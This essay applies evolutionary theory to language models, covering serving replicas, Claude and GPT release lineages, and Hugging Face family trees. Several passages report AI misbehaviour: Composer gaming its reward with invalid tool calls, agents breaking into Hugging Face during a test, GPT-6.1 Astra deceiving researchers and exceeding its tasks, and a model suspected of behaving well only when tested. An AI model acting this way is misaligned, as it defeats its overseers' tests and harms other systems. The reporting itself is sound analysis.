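*Decomposing Predictive Kubernetes Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving* (2026) gives file sizes of 14 to 140 gigabytes for models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Larger models do not fit on one GPU, the kind of chip that does most of the computation. vLLM's *DeepSeek R1*, a guide to running the open-weight model of that name, spreads its 671 billion weights over eight GPUs. Before a replica can answer requests, the system has to start the software, load the weights, plan memory use and warm up. *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* (2026) calls these steps too slow for sudden bursts of demand. In the tests of *CoCoScale* (2026), this startup, known as a cold start, took up to 241 seconds.

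Demand varies too much for a fixed number of replicas. According to *MOLT* (2026), the weekly peak was 4.1 times the average load in one set of usage records. In Microsoft's records, it was 1.7 times the average for a conversation service and 3.0 times for a coding service. Companies therefore use autoscalers, programs that add replicas as load rises and remove them as it falls. By default, an autoscaler keeps a replica for five minutes after the peak it served, then removes the entire replica.

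*Taming the Chaos* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes an autoscaler that ByteDance uses to adjust the number of running copies of its models across tens of thousands of GPUs. For some services, it follows a daily timetable. For most, it tracks how many tokens (short pieces of text) the copies generate per second. ByteDance also uses one group of machines to process the user's prompt and another to generate the reply.

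This makes it hard to say what one copy is. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) distinguishes a physical instance (a particular piece of hardware running the model for a time) from a virtual instance (the model as it runs on one conversation). A single conversation can pass through many physical instances. Replicas are the better unit for studying births and deaths, because the autoscaler starts and stops them, but conversations are better when memory passes from one to the next.

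### Copying DNA and copying a file

Proofreading brings the error rate of DNA copying down to about 1 in 10 million nucleotides. After copying, mismatch repair corrects most of the remaining errors, which lowers the rate about a thousandfold, to roughly 1 in 10 billion. Boudry and Friederich quote the same figure as an upper limit for cells like ours. *Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading* gives the size of a human cell's genome as 6.4 billion base pairs, so at that rate each new cell should receive about 0.64 errors.

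Measurements are slightly higher. *Measuring single cell divisions in human tissues from multi-region sequencing data* estimates 1.14 mutations per division in healthy blood formation and 1.37 in brain development. Such counts can include DNA damage as well as copying errors. Godfrey-Smith's estimate of 1.8 assumed a higher error rate. By any of these figures, a human cell division adds about one mutation.

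A 140-gigabyte file contains 1.12 trillion bits, so copying it as accurately as a cell copies DNA would leave about 112 of them wrong. Faulty equipment, electrical noise and cosmic rays can also change bits during digital copying. But software can detect such errors by comparing the copy's checksum, a short number computed from every bit of the file, with the original's. If the two differ, the software fetches the file again. With a 256-bit checksum, the chance that a randomly corrupted file passes is about 1 in 10^77.

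The few errors that occur don't build up from one replica to the next. A cell inherits a copy of its parent cell's DNA, including any mistakes, but a new replica normally loads its weights from the stored file, not from another replica. If a cosmic ray changed a weight in one replica's memory, the change would disappear when that replica stopped, and later replicas would be as close to the original as the first.

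If every replica has the same weights, the traits fixed by those weights do not vary and so cannot covary with fitness. The selection term of the Price equation is therefore zero for these traits, even if some replicas run for a month and others for an hour. The transmission term is also zero, because each new replica matches the old ones. H cannot be estimated, because calculating the slope would require dividing by a variance of zero. Continuity (C) cannot be scored either, because the whole population occupies one point on the fitness landscape.

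Hintze (2026) likewise concludes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that copies its own weights file replicates but cannot evolve. He also explains why organisms have not lost the ability to evolve. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection usually lowers the mutation rate until drift and the extra energy a cell needs to correct more errors stop it from falling further. A checksum takes very little computation, so nothing comparable keeps the error rate of file copying above zero.

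### What differs between copies

Two replicas with identical weights can answer the same question differently. The model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities.

Outputs vary even when the software always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to how busy the server is. A replica processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1. A tiny difference can change which token is most probable, and the rest of the answer then diverges. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism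 in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the type and number of GPUs can also change the output.

Faults and product settings can produce larger differences. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of hardware, and in August and September 2025 several bugs affected only some requests. InfoQ (2025) reports that in the worst hour, one bug sent 16 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. In spring 2026, users of the coding tool Claude Code complained about its quality for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes these complaints to three product changes, each of which affected a different part of the traffic while the model's weights stayed the same.

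For evolution, what matters is whether later copies receive a difference.

| What differs | Do later copies receive it? |
|---|---|
| The operator's standing instructions | Yes, until the operator edits them |
| The text of a conversation | Only if the same conversation continues on another replica |
| Random sampling | No |
| Batch size and hardware | Only if a later copy happens to run under the same conditions |
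| Stored memory | Yes, if later sessions read the same store |
| Compression of the weights | Yes, if they load the same compressed file |

The first row is less like heredity than it looks, because later copies get the instructions from the operator and would get them even if no earlier copy had run. Similarly, an animal's body cells can resemble one another because they share its diet.

Compressed versions are a clearer case of heritable variation. They store each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory but can change behaviour. DeepSeek-R1, for example, comes in 8-bit and 4-bit versions. A company that runs both has two types of replica with different weights, and each type is copied exactly. The share of 4-bit replicas could rise because they are cheaper to run. Their lower cost would be a distribution explanation for the change, but the population would produce no new types unless an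 engineer made one. V would be low because a single round of sorting would use up the variation.

### Demand, scheduling and location

Replicas run for very different lengths of time, but their own features explain almost none of the variation. One started just before the evening peak may shut down an hour later, while an identical one keeps running because the service needs a minimum number overnight. A machine's position in the network also matters at ByteDance, where Li and colleagues found that placing the machines that process prompts and those that generate replies under different network switches could cut the bandwidth between them by about 20 per cent. The scheduler therefore places related machines close together.

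No replica starts another, so we can use running time as a stand-in for offspring. Replicas with the same weights have the same lasting intrinsic traits, so those traits cannot explain why some run longer than others, and S is zero or close to it. A replica that happens to give an excellent answer may bring the company a new customer, but the customer's next question can go to any other replica.

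The fate of an animal's body cells also depends largely on location, but a skin cell with a helpful mutation can still spread locally. A replica does not acquire lasting changes to its weights or make new replicas, so it cannot spread in this way.

Competition (α) can be strong. If the load requires ten replicas and an eleventh starts, the autoscaler will soon remove one. Different models can also compete for a fixed set of GPUs. *CoCoScale* tested four model instances sharing four GPUs, and resources moved from instances with little work to those with too much. If the company can rent more machines, one model can grow without taking GPUs from another, and α falls. Among copies of a single model, even the strongest competition does not change the population, because the replica that survives is the same as the one it displaces.

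### Weights as germ line, running copies as soma

The weights file resembles a germ line, and the running copies resemble the soma, the rest of the body's cells, in two ways. First, what a copy does normally doesn't affect the file, just as a tan doesn't affect a person's eggs or sperm. Second, every copy starts from the same file, much as an animal starts from one fertilized egg, so differences between old copies don't reach new ones.

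But the genomes of body cells change. According to *The Dynamics of Somatic Mutagenesis During Life in Humans*, cells in adult tissues gain between 9 and 56 mutations a year, compared with 0.74 in female germ cells and 2.7 in male ones. Body cells therefore vary more than germ cells, and selection among them can produce cancer. A replica's weights gain no mutations in normal use, so a company's replicas cannot produce anything like a tumour by this route.

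The soma also builds and protects the germ line. When an animal dies young, its eggs or sperm die too, so selection on bodies changes what germ lines carry. But switching off a replica, or even all of them, leaves the weights file intact, and the company can start new replicas from it. A replica's success or failure affects the file only when the company reviews the model's overall performance and keeps, changes or retires it.

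An animal's genome has to build a body through development, whereas a running model computes directly with the numbers in its weight file. Researchers can build agents whose inheritance works more like a genome. In *Machine Zygote* (2026), each agent inherits a list of numbers that affects its behaviour only by setting up a process of development, which then builds the working agent. Experimenters can therefore vary inheritance, development and learning separately, which they cannot do with a deployed model's single set of weights.

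A company also chooses to keep the file separate from its replicas, and engineers can remove that separation much more easily than they could undo an animal's early separation of germ cells from body cells.

### Writing back what copies learn

Some companies already pass on what running copies learn, through stored memory or through the weights. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced "dreaming" for agents that run on its platform. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and reorganizes the memory that later sessions read. Developers can let it update the memory automatically or review each change first. The legal AI company Harvey reported that its agents' completion rates rose about sixfold in its tests with dreaming, partly because the agents remembered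 workarounds for particular file types.

How much stored memory resembles heredity depends on which sessions read it. Suppose 10 of 100 sessions discover a workaround, and every later session reads it from a shared store. The proportion of sessions that know it rises from 0.1 to 1. But a later session knows the workaround no matter which earlier session is treated as its parent, so the slope that estimates H is 0. The later sessions also no longer differ in this respect. If each earlier session had one successor, the whole change would fall in the transmission term of the Price equation.

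Now suppose each of the 100 sessions belongs to a different user with a separate store. The workaround carries over to the 10 users' later sessions but not to other users' sessions, so H for this trait is close to 1 and the variation lasts. If those 10 users start more sessions because their agents work better, the workaround spreads by selection. The individuals here are sessions with their memories, since any replica can run any session.

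Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stores that a whole organization can read and others that belong to one user. The platform logs which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can restore an earlier version. Researchers could use such a log to trace parentage, which is often the hardest part of measuring heredity in the wild.

The company Cursor uses interactions with its coding model, Composer, to update the model's weights through reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the result for serious regressions and deploys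 it. Random differences between answers, which normally disappear with the conversation, can therefore affect every later copy.

The cycle can also reinforce behaviour that nobody wanted. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a software tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. The team fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. At another point, Composer began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, and the team changed the reward again.

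Even so, Cursor's method barely moves the running copies towards the paradigm region. It pools what happened across many users into one update, and the new version replaces the old one. The model changes several times a day, but the copies running at any moment are mostly alike. A/B tests are a partial exception, because two heritable variants run side by side for different users, and their own features affect which one the company keeps. In one such test of Composer 1.5, the improved version's edits persisted in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

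For its models to come much closer to a paradigm population, a company would have to keep many versions running for a long time, train each version's successors only on data from that version's users, and give more machines to the versions people used most. Hintze lists a related possibility, in which a model copies its weights and fine-tunes the copy on text that is inherited with variation, but he has not tested it.

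## Successive models from one developer

A running copy normally does not change the weights file it came from, but the developer can replace that file with a new one. If each released set of weights counts as an individual, each release is a birth, and the population is a developer's model family, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. These individuals differ from one another in lasting ways, unlike running copies of one model.

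### Two years of Claude releases

Anthropic sells Claude models in several classes. Haiku is the smallest and cheapest, followed by Sonnet and Opus. In 2026 Anthropic added a more capable class under two names, Mythos for approved organizations and Fable for general use. Most of the launch dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes*, and the last comes from Releasebot's *Claude Developer Platform Updates & Release Notes*. The months in the first two rows come from the models' official names. The retirement dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

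| Model | Launch | Retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 19 February 2026 |
| Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | Not before 15 October 2026 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Due 22 January 2027 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Not before 5 February 2027 |
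| Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | Not before 17 February 2027 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Announced, no date yet |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | Not before 16 April 2027 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | Not before 28 May 2027 |
| Fable 5, Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Not before 9 June 2027 |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | Not before 30 June 2027 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Not before 24 July 2027 |
| Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Not before 1 September 2027 |
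| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Not before 22 September 2027 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September 2026 | Not before 28 September 2027 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October 2026 | Not before 7 October 2027 |
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Not before 9 November 2027 |

Anthropic launched 7 named models in 2025 and 16 in 2026. It also retired 8 older models, from Claude 2.0 in July 2025 to Claude Haiku 3 in April 2026.

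The earliest retirement date for every active model is one year after its launch, and the 2025 models that have already been retired lasted 12 to 14 months. This looks more like retirement at a fixed age than selection for fitness. The schedule allows some exceptions, since Haiku 4.5 is still active past its earliest retirement date.

Counting names also overstates the number of individuals. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two products on 9 June, but it explains that they are the same underlying model, so they share one set of weights. Fable 5 also has classifiers, separate AI systems that stop it from answering certain requests.

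### What passes from one model to the next

Many open-weight models have a public lineage, but outsiders usually have to guess which model a proprietary one descends from. Between November 2025 and September 2026, a new Opus appeared every 42 to 73 days. Some of these models probably began from an earlier one's weights, but a company can also train several models in parallel, and version numbers are a marketing decision.

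Godfrey-Smith's test for a parent is whether the new individual exists mainly because of the earlier one. Whether an earlier model counts as a parent of a later one therefore depends on what the developer carried over.

One model is most clearly the parent of another when a developer trains its weights further to make the new model, as Cursor does with Composer several times a day, because the new model starts as an exact copy of the old one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions large reinforcement learning runs for "future versions of Astra", a line of models that began with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Each of those versions may start from the previous version's weights or from a newly trained base model.

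Shared training data do not make the earlier model a parent, because the later one would have learned the same things even if the earlier one had never existed. This reasoning does not apply if the earlier model helped create the data, for instance through its conversations with users. Anthropic has promised not to train new Claude models on the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic that it keeps for 30 days to detect misuse.

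Engineers also carry code and methods from one model to the next. Since February 2026, OpenAI has strengthened its protections against cyber misuse with each launch. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that look for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity. For GPT-6 Astra, it built on those protections and trained the model itself to refuse more reliably. A later model can benefit from this work regardless of which weights it starts from. The parent here is the previous recipe, which engineers copy and edit, and the models are products of the recipes.

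An earlier model's failures can also affect the recipe. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI used the incident in preparing Astra's safeguards and built a test with similar opportunities for attack. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56 per cent of the simulated tests, while Astra never did. If engineers train a model against its predecessor's faults, the model can lack a trait because its predecessor had it, which is the opposite of heredity.

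The remaining route is distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate the outputs of another. The earlier model is a parent in the formal sense, since it shapes the new model without supplying any of its weights. But the parentage is partial, because the new model may learn from several teachers and from ordinary text, and may be much smaller than any of its teachers. If the new model takes its weights from one model and imitates another, older one, it undergoes what Boudry and Friederich call oblique transmission, which is inheritance from members of an older generation who are not one's parents.

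Distillation can also happen between companies. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts by others to train competing models on Claude's outputs. When Fable 5's classifiers detect such an attempt, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the rival would learn from a less capable Claude model. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as developers share improvements across lineages. An improvement that rivals can copy also gives its first owner less of a lasting advantage.

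### Few births and chosen variation

Sixteen births a year is very few for evolution by undirected mutation. In the earlier example of the eye, the last mutation occurred once in ten million births. At Anthropic's 2026 rate, a change that rare would take about 600,000 years to appear. Claude models improve much faster because engineers decide what to change and usually have some idea of what the change will do.

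Boudry and Friederich expect AI development to proceed by large designed leaps and wholesale replacements, whether the designers are people or self-improving AI systems. Paradigm populations, by contrast, change through small variations and recombinations. Releases every few weeks suggest that many steps in AI development are smaller than Boudry and Friederich expect. But small steps chosen by engineers are still directed, so frequent releases do little to bring the population closer to the paradigm region.

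A developer's releases show only part of the variation among its models. Developers compare many smaller training runs before they commit to a large one, and OpenAI refers to "smaller experimental training runs" that it held back after the Hugging Face incident. If recipes are the individuals, these runs add many members to the population, and a change that works in a small experiment can spread to every later model. This larger population has higher V than the released models alone and probably more room for selection, but outsiders can see almost none of the experimental runs.

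Much of the variation among the released models is between products sold side by side. Anthropic sells a cheap Haiku and an expensive Fable because customers want both, and Haiku does not have to outcompete Fable to have a successor. Similarly, an insect colony produces both workers and queens, and the differences between them are not evidence that one type is about to replace the other.

### What ablation experiments measure

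The closest thing to data on continuity (C) comes from research on architectures, the designs that determine how the parts of a neural network fit together. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, compiled 935 ablation experiments from 161 papers and compared their effects with those of biological mutations. In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or alter one component of a design, keep everything else the same, and measure how performance changes. Spiro scores the effect as

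Δ = (ablated score − full score) / |full score|

so if removing a component lowers an image classifier's accuracy from 80 to 76 per cent, Δ is −0.05.

In 568 of the experiments, researchers removed a component completely. This made performance worse in 68 per cent of cases, made no real difference in 19 per cent and improved it in 13 per cent. For comparison, Spiro gives figures for mutations: 69 per cent are harmful and 4 per cent beneficial in a virus called VSV, 60 and 3 per cent in yeast, and 55 and 5 per cent in humans. The distributions also have similar shapes, with many small effects and a few very large harmful ones. Spiro concludes that the fitness landscape determines this shape, regardless of who or what is searching it, and attributes the higher share of beneficial changes in AI to engineers testing changes they think might help.

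The match in shape is weaker evidence than it looks. Spiro had measurements of individual mutations for only two of the organisms and generated artificial samples for the others from published summaries. The parameter β, which describes the spread of the harmful effects, is 0.65 for AI, compared with about 0.4 for fruit flies, 0.3 for mice and 0.2 for humans. Spiro places the AI value within a biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, but 0.65 is slightly above that range. Spiro also acknowledges that a similar shape could appear in any system made of distinct parts, including ordinary software, and bases the case for a link to evolution on additional patterns in how architectures diversified.

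The 13 per cent figure for beneficial changes is also quite uncertain. Spiro collected 140 of the experiments by hand, all of them removals, and none improved performance. A language model extracted the other 795 from papers, and 15.3 per cent of those were beneficial. Spiro's explanation is that the extracted set also includes substitutions, which more often help. But the two sets differ even when only removals are counted. None of the removals collected by hand was beneficial, so all the beneficial ones must be among the 428 that the model extracted, where they make up about 17 per cent. Either the papers chosen by hand were unusual or the language model made mistakes.

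The study provides only limited evidence about C. Changes to settings harmed performance in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 68 per cent for complete removals, as one would expect if smaller steps on the landscape tend to have smaller effects. But replacing a component with a simpler one was harmful in 72 per cent of cases, so the harm does not rise steadily with the size of the change. The experiments also measure benchmark scores, whereas C concerns reproductive success. A design can lose two points on a benchmark and still be the most copied because it is cheaper to run.

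Ablation experiments, which remove parts from a finished design, are also a poor guide to the steps that produced it. Suppose engineers try a hundred additions to a design and keep the ten that help. Removing any of those ten will probably make the design worse, so nearly all the published ablations will show harm, even though every change the engineers kept was an improvement and 90 per cent of the additions they tried were useless. The results would look the same if the engineers had tried only 20 of the additions and kept the same ten. Ablations test the parts that were kept, much as knocking out a gene shows what the gene does now but not how it evolved.

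Developers also change several things at once and adjust the rest of the design to suit, while an ablation holds everything else fixed. Two successive models can have the same architecture and differ only in their data and training, and experiments on architecture would miss those differences. No one has yet measured C for the steps between one Claude or GPT model and the next.

### Resemblance without descent

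Even perfect records of every model's behaviour would not give a reliable estimate of H. Suppose all of one company's models agree with about 20 per cent of users' false statements and all of another's with about 40 per cent, with a random scatter of two percentage points around each figure. No model inherits anything from the one before it. If we plot each model's rate against its predecessor's, the slope is 0 within either company but about 0.96 when we pool the two, because a model with a high rate usually follows another from the same company.

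Comparing models only within a company removes this error but leaves few data points. It also doesn't remove the effects of gradual changes in the company's recipe, because models released close together are made with similar versions of it.

In its automated assessment, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception and cooperation with misuse, similar to that of Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 might have inherited this from an earlier model's weights, but the similarity could equally come from applying similar safety training to two separate models. Testing before release would also make released models look alike, since a model that behaved much worse would be less likely to be released.

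Designs can converge even when they come from different companies. Spiro lists 14 architectural features that research groups in different fields invented three to five times each, including attention, which lets a network weigh the relevance of different parts of its input. He treats these counts as upper limits because researchers read one another's work.

A developer could test how much of the resemblance between successive models comes from descent by training two successors with the same data and methods, one starting from the earlier model's weights and the other from scratch. If both resembled the earlier model equally, its weights would have contributed nothing to the resemblance. This experiment would be very expensive for a large model.

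### Quality, access and price

Assessing intrinsic dependence (S) requires a measure of success. A proprietary model's success can be measured either by how many successors developers make from it, which is mostly secret, or by how much people use it, which is easier to observe but depends on many things besides the model.

Access can affect how much a model is used. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, as identical twins have the same genes, but at launch anyone could use Fable 5, and only a small group of security and infrastructure organizations could use Mythos 5. Any resulting difference in use could not have come from the weights.

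Use of Fable 5 also depended on decisions about access. Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June, three days after launch, and restored them on 1 July. At launch, it had planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would need to buy usage credits until Anthropic had enough computing capacity. User counts from that summer would have reflected the suspension and limited computing capacity as well as the model's quality.

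A model's price depends on both its intrinsic features and its developer's decisions. A model that needs less computation is cheaper to run, but the company decides what to charge and how much of the cost to absorb. Anthropic said at launch that Opus 5 came close to Fable 5 at half the price. Two months later it launched Opus 5.5, which performs about as well as Fable 5.1 on most work and costs 40 per cent less to run than Opus 5. Customers who moved to these models were responding to both the weights and Anthropic's pricing.

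Popularity with users doesn't guarantee success with the developer, either. When users campaigned to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o, VentureBeat reported a critic's argument that the campaign was evidence against the model, because its training had made it so good at flattering and mirroring people that they resisted its retirement. OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o, from August and November 2024, in January 2027. It plans to shut down GPT-5, from August 2025, a month earlier, so the older model will have lasted almost twice as long. The dates alone don't show whether users' affection, low running costs or something else kept it available.

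### Competition and retirement

Models from one developer compete for the machines that run them. Anthropic says it retires old models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". Reproductive competition (α) is therefore high when chips are scarce. But it is not absolute, because 16 named Claude models were active at the end of November 2026, including every Opus since 4.6.

The company also influences which model takes over a retired model's users. It recommended that users of Sonnet 4 move to Sonnet 5.5, and users of Opus 4 to Opus 4.8. These recommendations do not follow lines of descent. The suggested replacement for Claude 1.0 is Haiku 4.5, a small model whose name places it three generations later and which is probably no more closely related to Claude 1.0 than any other model is.

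Retirement differs from death because a retired model's weights can be kept and used again. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them public again at some point. It still offers Claude Opus 3 to paying subscribers, although it formally retired the model in January 2026. Developers can also start new training from a stored model years later, much as a seed from a seed bank can still grow.

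The clearest descendants in OpenAI's family are the versions that customers make by fine-tuning its models. Each has a known parent and heritable differences from it. OpenAI shuts these versions down together with the base model, so even one that works well cannot outlast its parent on OpenAI's servers, much as a helpful mutation in a skin cell is lost when the body dies. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers will be unable to create new versions through OpenAI's self-service platform.

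### Selection before release

A developer can also reject a model before any customer uses it. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns from internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that the model tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

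OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, so the decision shows that a developer sometimes selects against a more capable model because of how it behaves. S was high at this stage because the decision depended on the model's own behaviour, and price and marketing had not yet had any effect. Dog breeders select in this way, and this kind of selection is central to Boudry and Friederich's argument that AI systems may become domesticated.

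The example does not show how often this happens. Developers seldom announce the models they abandon, so there is no count of failures to compare with releases. Some selection happens even earlier. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that Astra and similar models must pass before staff can use them internally.

Selection by tests also does not necessarily favour models that behave well elsewhere. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released, was remarkably aware of being evaluated, raising the concern that it might be pretending to behave well in order to pass. If some models behave well everywhere and others only when they detect a test, both kinds pass, so repeated testing cannot make the first kind more common than the second.

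The decision also leaves the cause of the behaviour in place unless engineers find it. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, and a planned successor failed on alignment within weeks. If the fault came from the training recipe, the next model could develop it again without inheriting anything from GPT-6.1 Astra. If engineers correct the rejected model and train a later version from its weights, GPT-6.1 Astra will have offspring despite never being released.

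## Open-weight models and their derivatives

When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the versions that customers made from it. Developers of open-weight models have no such control. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can change them and publish the result, which others can then change again. Hugging Face is the main platform for this. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang et al., 2026) counted 2,556,240 models there on 3 February 2026. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) counted 2,669,509 on 28 February, which suggests about 4,500 new models a day. At that rate, Hugging Face would add ten million new models in about six years, while Anthropic would take about 600,000 years to produce as many at its own rate.

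### Four ways to make a new model

Wei and colleagues sort derivatives into four kinds.

| Kind | Parents | What it keeps of them | Number, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | One | All the weights, unchanged, plus a small new set | 270,177 |
| Fine-tune | One | The design, and the weights as a starting point | 243,502 |
| Compressed version | One | Every weight, but less precisely | 124,908 |
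| Merge | Two or more | A combination of the parents' weights | 14,455 |

Fine-tuning can change any of the parent model's weights. To make an adapter, a developer keeps those weights fixed and trains a small extra set that works alongside them. The published file often holds only the extra set, so it is useless without the parent model.

Compressed versions of a model are rather like body cells, in that they seldom have offspring of their own. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) report in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* that IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 direct derivatives, of which 13 were compressed versions and five were fine-tunes. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had derivatives in turn.

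The simplest merge averages the parents' weights, position by position. This usually works only for fine-tunes of the same base model, because in unrelated models the same position does different jobs. Averaging is a form of blending inheritance, which was a problem for Darwin's theory because it uses up variation. If x and y are the values of one weight in two parents chosen at random, then

Var((x + y)/2) = Var(x)/2

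so each round of averaging halves the variance. Genes avoid this because offspring receive them whole. A merged model's behaviour, however, need not lie halfway between its parents' behaviour even if its weights do.

Other merges are more like the partnership between the fungus and the alga in a lichen, where neither partner could replace the other. The parents of Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, for example, include a Google model that processes images and a language model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

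### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues collected metadata for 1.86 million models, including the tags in which uploaders name the model they started from. They used these tags to link parents to offspring and build family trees. They compared relatives using only fine-tunes, which gave them 191,072 parent–offspring links and about 120 million pairs of siblings, too many to compare without sampling.

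They did not compare the weights. Their stand-in for DNA was the metadata text, which lists a model's licence, languages, task and so on. They turned each model's text into a list of numbers, v, that records how often each term appears and gives rare terms more weight. The similarity of models i and j is then

(vᵢ · vⱼ) / (|vᵢ| |vⱼ|)

which is 1 if the two texts use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. Laufer and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other measures of similarity, and with model cards, the descriptions that developers write for users. The general pattern held each time.

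Members of a family resembled one another much more than random pairs did. But siblings were more alike than parents and offspring, which is the reverse of what random mutation would produce. Two siblings have two sets of changes between them, and a parent and its offspring have only one. Suppose each offspring's trait equals its parent's plus a shift d that all the siblings share, plus a random deviation with variance σ². The average squared differences are

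parent and offspring: d² + σ²

two siblings: 2σ²

Siblings are therefore closer to each other than to their parent whenever d² is greater than σ². Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutation in these families is fast and directed.

Some of the shared shift may come from how the models are documented. Siblings carry the same tag naming their parent, which the parent lacks, and popular fine-tuning tools fill in parts of the metadata and model card automatically. About 30 per cent of derivatives have cards labelled as automatically generated. A shared shift also does not mean that H is low, because it leaves the slope between parents and offspring unchanged.

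Several traits change in a consistent direction. Licences changed in 15 per cent of 320,065 parent–offspring links, and the 20 most common licences can be ordered so that 84 per cent of those changes run from an earlier licence to a later one. Restrictive licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, tend to come early and permissive ones late. Some developers evidently drop terms that the parent's licence requires them to pass on. The listed task changed in 23 per cent of links, again mostly in one direction. Offspring list fewer languages than their parents, usually keeping or adding English, and their model cards are about half as long.

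Laufer and colleagues call these trends "drifts", although biologists use that word for random change. The researchers suggest that the trends reflect environmental pressures, such as demand for products in English. But a difference between parents and offspring is transmission bias, which can occur without selection. Testing for selection would require checking whether English-only models have more offspring than multilingual ones.

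Abilities are a better test of heredity than licences. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian 2026) uses the same collection to trace the ability to process images together with text. Of 22,928 fine-tunes of text-only models, 50 (0.2 per cent) had this ability. Of 1,526 fine-tunes of models that had it, 1,005 (66 per cent) kept it. For a yes-or-no trait, the slope is the difference between these two rates, so H is about 0.66. The true figure may be higher, because Cebrian relied on task tags to identify the ability, and a model can still process images after its developer changes its tag.

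H also differs between abilities. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) examined 2,934 models and found that knowledge and complex reasoning stayed close to the parent's level, while instruction-following changed a great deal during fine-tuning and merging. Knowing a model's ancestry improved predictions of its benchmark scores.

About 60 per cent of the image-and-text models had no recorded parent. Developers usually build such a model by connecting an image-processing network to a language model and training the two together, and ordinary fine-tuning rarely involves such a large, deliberate change. A few of these founders had most of the descendants. One of them, Donut, was the parent in 28 per cent of the parent-child links between image-and-text models. Biologists call this a founder effect, because the later population inherits whatever traits its few founders happened to have.

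### Descent without records

Tags miss many relationships between models. Qwen3 followed Qwen2, but Wei and colleagues note that the platform records no link between them. Researchers have therefore tried to infer descent from the models themselves, as biologists infer it from DNA.

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models using only their weights. Broad statistical properties of the weights separated models with independent origins, and finer geometric comparisons distinguished close relatives. *LLM DNA* (2025) instead builds a tree of models from their behaviour. Without using release dates, the method placed Llama 2 before Llama 3 and generally placed models from 2023 before those from 2025. Longer branches in the Qwen and Gemma families suggest that their behaviour changed faster than Llama's.

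A model's behaviour is an imperfect guide to its ancestry. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares the probabilities that models assign to a single token of output. For 59.5 per cent of the 163 models, the nearest neighbour belonged to the same documented family, against 18.4 per cent by chance. Dividing the tree built from these comparisons into 19 groups recovered the families only weakly.

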